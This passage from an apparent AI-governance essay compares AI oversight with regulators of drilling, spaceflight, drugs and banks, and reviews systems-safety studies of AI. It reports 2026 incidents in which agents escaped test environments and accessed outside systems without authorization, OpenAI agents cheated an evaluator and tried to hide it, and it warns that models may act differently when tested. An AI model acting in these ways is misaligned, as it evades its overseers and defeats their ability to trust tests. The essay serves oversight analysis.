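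Companies can also weaken a regulator by hiring people who understand its work. By the time Singer and colleagues published their guide to implementing California's law, one contributor to the guide had moved to Anthropic and an adviser had moved to OpenAI. Another contributor had joined the California Office of Emergency Services, so the state also gained expertise. These moves suggest that governments and developers draw on the same small group of experts. They do not show that the guide favors the companies, and the guide discloses all of them.

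### Promoting AI while policing it

The conflict between promotion and safety was harmful at the Minerals Management Service (MMS) because the agency was under constant pressure to raise revenue and issue permits quickly. AI offices can have similar goals without facing the same pressure.

The European AI Office enforces the AI Act and also works on innovation. It reported on both at a meeting of the Act's Advisory Forum on 16 November 2026 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Unlike MMS, it does not collect large royalties from the companies it oversees. OpenAI and Anthropic are American, so European officials may find it easier to restrain them than to restrain a promising European developer. So far, the Commission has asked increasingly specific questions but has not announced any violation. That response is slow if the Commission already has enough evidence, but reasonable if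 it is still trying to find out what happened.

Australia's AI Safety Institute is part of the industry department, and the government wants American AI companies to invest in the country (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). On 10 November 2026 the government announced plans for a separate regulator to enforce safety rules, with the institute providing technical advice. The plan resembles the separation of offshore leasing from safety regulation after Deepwater Horizon. Its effect will depend on which minister the regulator reports to and whether the regulator gets its own experts. The government has not always put investment first, as it has also refused to exempt OpenAI and Anthropic from copyright rules on training data.

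New York put its AI office inside the state's financial regulator. This avoids making a business development agency responsible for AI safety, although the governor still has an interest in both the industry and public protection.

The larger problem at the US federal level is a missing controller. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is voluntary, so a developer can break its promises without violating the law. The SEC's program for Bear Stearns had a similar weakness.

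### Risks that several developers share

Supervisors who inspected banks one at a time before 2008 missed the danger from assets that many banks held. AI developers can share a source of risk too. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, got into the systems of real organizations from a third-party test environment that should not have been connected to the internet. If several developers used the same faulty environment, inspectors who examined only one of them would not learn how many others were exposed.

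Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance per year of an agent escaping from a test. If the causes are independent, the chance that all five have an escape in the same year is $0.02^5$, or about three in a billion. If the only cause is a fault in a test environment they all use, that chance is 2 percent. An inspector who visited only one developer would estimate that developer's risk at 2 percent in either case.

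The incidents of 2026 involved more than two companies. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen also mentioned Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organizations that evaluate models. Laws written for developers may not cover such evaluators. New York's main rules, for example, apply to those who train frontier models, so they would not require an organization that only tests models to report an incident it caused.

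However, AI oversight meets only part of the condition from banking. An escape at one developer does not make an escape at another more likely in the way that one bank's sales reduced another's equity. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face attack was even useful, because it led Anthropic to check about 141,000 of its own test transcripts. Anthropic found three cases of unauthorized access, and later a fourth.

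Competition is a closer parallel. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that a developer that slows down alone risks losing its place to competitors without making the world safer. Each company can have good reason to move faster than any of them thinks wise, just as each bank had good reason to sell during a panic. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for the industry to slow its improvement of frontier models, and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Their statements support this explanation, but the leaders of the biggest developers might also benefit if governments slowed down smaller competitors.

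A body that monitored the whole industry could look for shared test environments and compare incident reports. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and three advocacy groups have asked European leaders to support it. Like the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, the board might identify shared risks but have to rely on others to act on them.

### Controls that are too new to decay

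Cuts to safety staff at NASA and in Ontario looked harmless at first because years passed before anyone died.

AI oversight does not meet this condition yet. Most of the laws are less than a year old or have not taken effect, and incidents in 2026 have pushed governments toward stronger rules. Australia announced its planned regulator two months after OpenAI's email. New York's attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November. The next day, California recommended new legislation on safety standards, ongoing oversight and emergencies (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

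The foam strikes suggest another way these controls could weaken. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about security incidents involving its agents. If most such incidents are minor, officials may come to treat them as routine maintenance, as NASA treated damaged tiles. The "low impact" label on the Medicare breach was accurate as far as anyone knew, but it was based on the data the agent had reached and gave little indication of what a more capable agent might do with the same access. The UN panel similarly said that stopping an incident now does not assure that people will be able to control more capable systems.

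Voluntary commitments could weaken sooner than laws, because a company can abandon a commitment without persuading a legislature. Near-miss reports would help a regulator notice this weakening before it caused serious harm, if the regulator kept enough staff to read them.

### Safety studies of AI rarely include a regulator

Several researchers have applied Leveson's ideas to AI, but most have focused on what happens inside a company or around a product. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) adapts her general lessons to AI and lists audits as one way to get feedback about a system that drifts toward danger. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) connects STPA to the safety procedures that AI companies already use. For example, tests of an AI model inform a controller's process model, and monitoring provides feedback.

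*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) analyzes a company that uses an AI coding agent on its own software. It treats the company's safety and security team, a software engineer and the agent itself as controllers. Among other actions, it examines the safety team shutting down an agent, which can go wrong if a warning reaches the team late. All three controllers are inside the company, so the analysis cannot show whether a government would have found out in time.

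*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) has a broader scope, including failures caused by governance and organizational structure. It offers a framework for people responsible for particular AI systems and leaves open whether the framework would work for AI that is at least as capable as humans. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which looks for lessons in past disasters, also leaves open whether STAMP is useful for AI. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) uses Leveson's work to criticize an international report for taking too technical a view of safety.

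*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest model of public oversight, but for a much simpler system. It uses STPA to study software that helps officials in a Dutch city decide who qualifies for welfare. The software applies written legal rules and does not learn from data. The control structure in the study includes the city council, the national ministry, the courts and the municipal ombudsman, who investigates citizens' complaints.

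Eight people from the city, the ombudsman's office and civil society groups took part, and six of them drew maps of the system in workshops. The researchers found several ways oversight could fail. Officials might handle complaints one at a time and miss an error that affected many people. The ombudsman might also be unable to answer a complaint because the city's risk assessment mentioned legal tests of the software without describing them. The assessment also recorded no error rate, on the grounds that "it is so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

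These hazards are plausible, but the researchers did not find that they had caused a wrongful denial of benefits. Nobody seems to have published a comparable model of the European AI Office or the state agencies that oversee frontier developers. Researchers could build one by tracing an incident report from the company to the official who can act on it, and working out what would happen if either delayed or misunderstood it. The emails about the Medicare breach already contain much of the evidence needed for such a study of Australia.

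### Where AI differs from drugs, spacecraft, wells and banks

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, who had studied the FDA's review deadlines, and Carson Ezell considered whether governments should approve frontier models as the FDA approves drugs. They saw several obstacles: the product is hard to define, its possible harms are deeply uncertain and can spread, and many different parties help to build and use it. They thought governments could overcome some of these problems by improving their tests and learning from other kinds of regulation.

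*Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), by the American research institute AI Now, emphasizes that the FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale, because companies need its permission to sell it. There is no general equivalent for AI. New York's law requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, as National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) explains, but the developer doesn't have to wait for the state to approve the model. The regulator has to find a reason to intervene after the release, as the FDA had to with Vioxx, and by then many people may depend on the product.

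Approval before release would have missed the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during testing. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* notes that the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, except for tests under real-world conditions. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which reported on the Commission's investigation in October, describes a dispute over whether the Act applies. Some legal experts think the exemption means it does not, but a Commission official argued that it does once a model escapes and affects the European market. New York's quarterly summaries of internal risks are better suited than a one-time approval to problems that arise during testing, though developers write the summaries themselves.

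A drug also stays the same after approval, so doctors in 2004 could still learn something about Vioxx from a trial in 2000. A developer can change an AI model after release, and a test of the old version may then be misleading. Even with rule-based software, people in the Dutch study could not tell whether the city's risk assessments applied to the version in use. New York's phrase "substantially modified" raises a related problem, because the developer will usually be the first to decide whether a change is substantial, which gives it some control over what the state hears about. NASA's shuttle program had similar control when it could classify a problem as familiar and keep it away from a review panel.

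Regulators have no agreed way to measure harm from AI either. In the Vioxx case, people disputed how many heart attacks the drug had caused but agreed on what a heart attack was. An AI incident can be anything from a harmless visit to a forbidden website to a serious attack, so incident counts are of little use unless companies use the same definition. A company that searches its records carefully will also report more incidents than one that does not. OpenAI has said it spends more than \$500,000 a day searching for past misbehavior. A regulator that simply punished the company with the highest count would discourage others from doing the same.

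The speed of change makes delays more harmful. Singer and colleagues describe a dilemma in which governments may lock in poor rules if they act too early and leave people exposed if they wait. Regular inspections can also become outdated quickly. If the number of agents a company runs doubles every four months, the company will have eight times as many by the next annual audit. Even between quarterly reports, the number would grow by about 70 percent. Rosenbacke and colleagues want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and to check it, which would at least show whether checking is falling behind.

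A model, unlike a drug, may also behave differently because it is being tested. Crews in the Gulf of Mexico who stopped work until an inspector left were hard to assess for a similar reason. The UN panel described OpenAI agents that cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. It also warned that safeguards may fail once AI systems understand them well enough to plan around them. Cheating on a test does not prove that a model deliberately acts safely to win approval, but it makes a good test result less convincing.

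MMS could have learned more from unannounced inspections. For AI, the equivalent would be a test that the model cannot distinguish from ordinary use, combined with monitoring after release. Both the testing and the monitoring may become harder. In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic about reports that new frontier models are more difficult to monitor.
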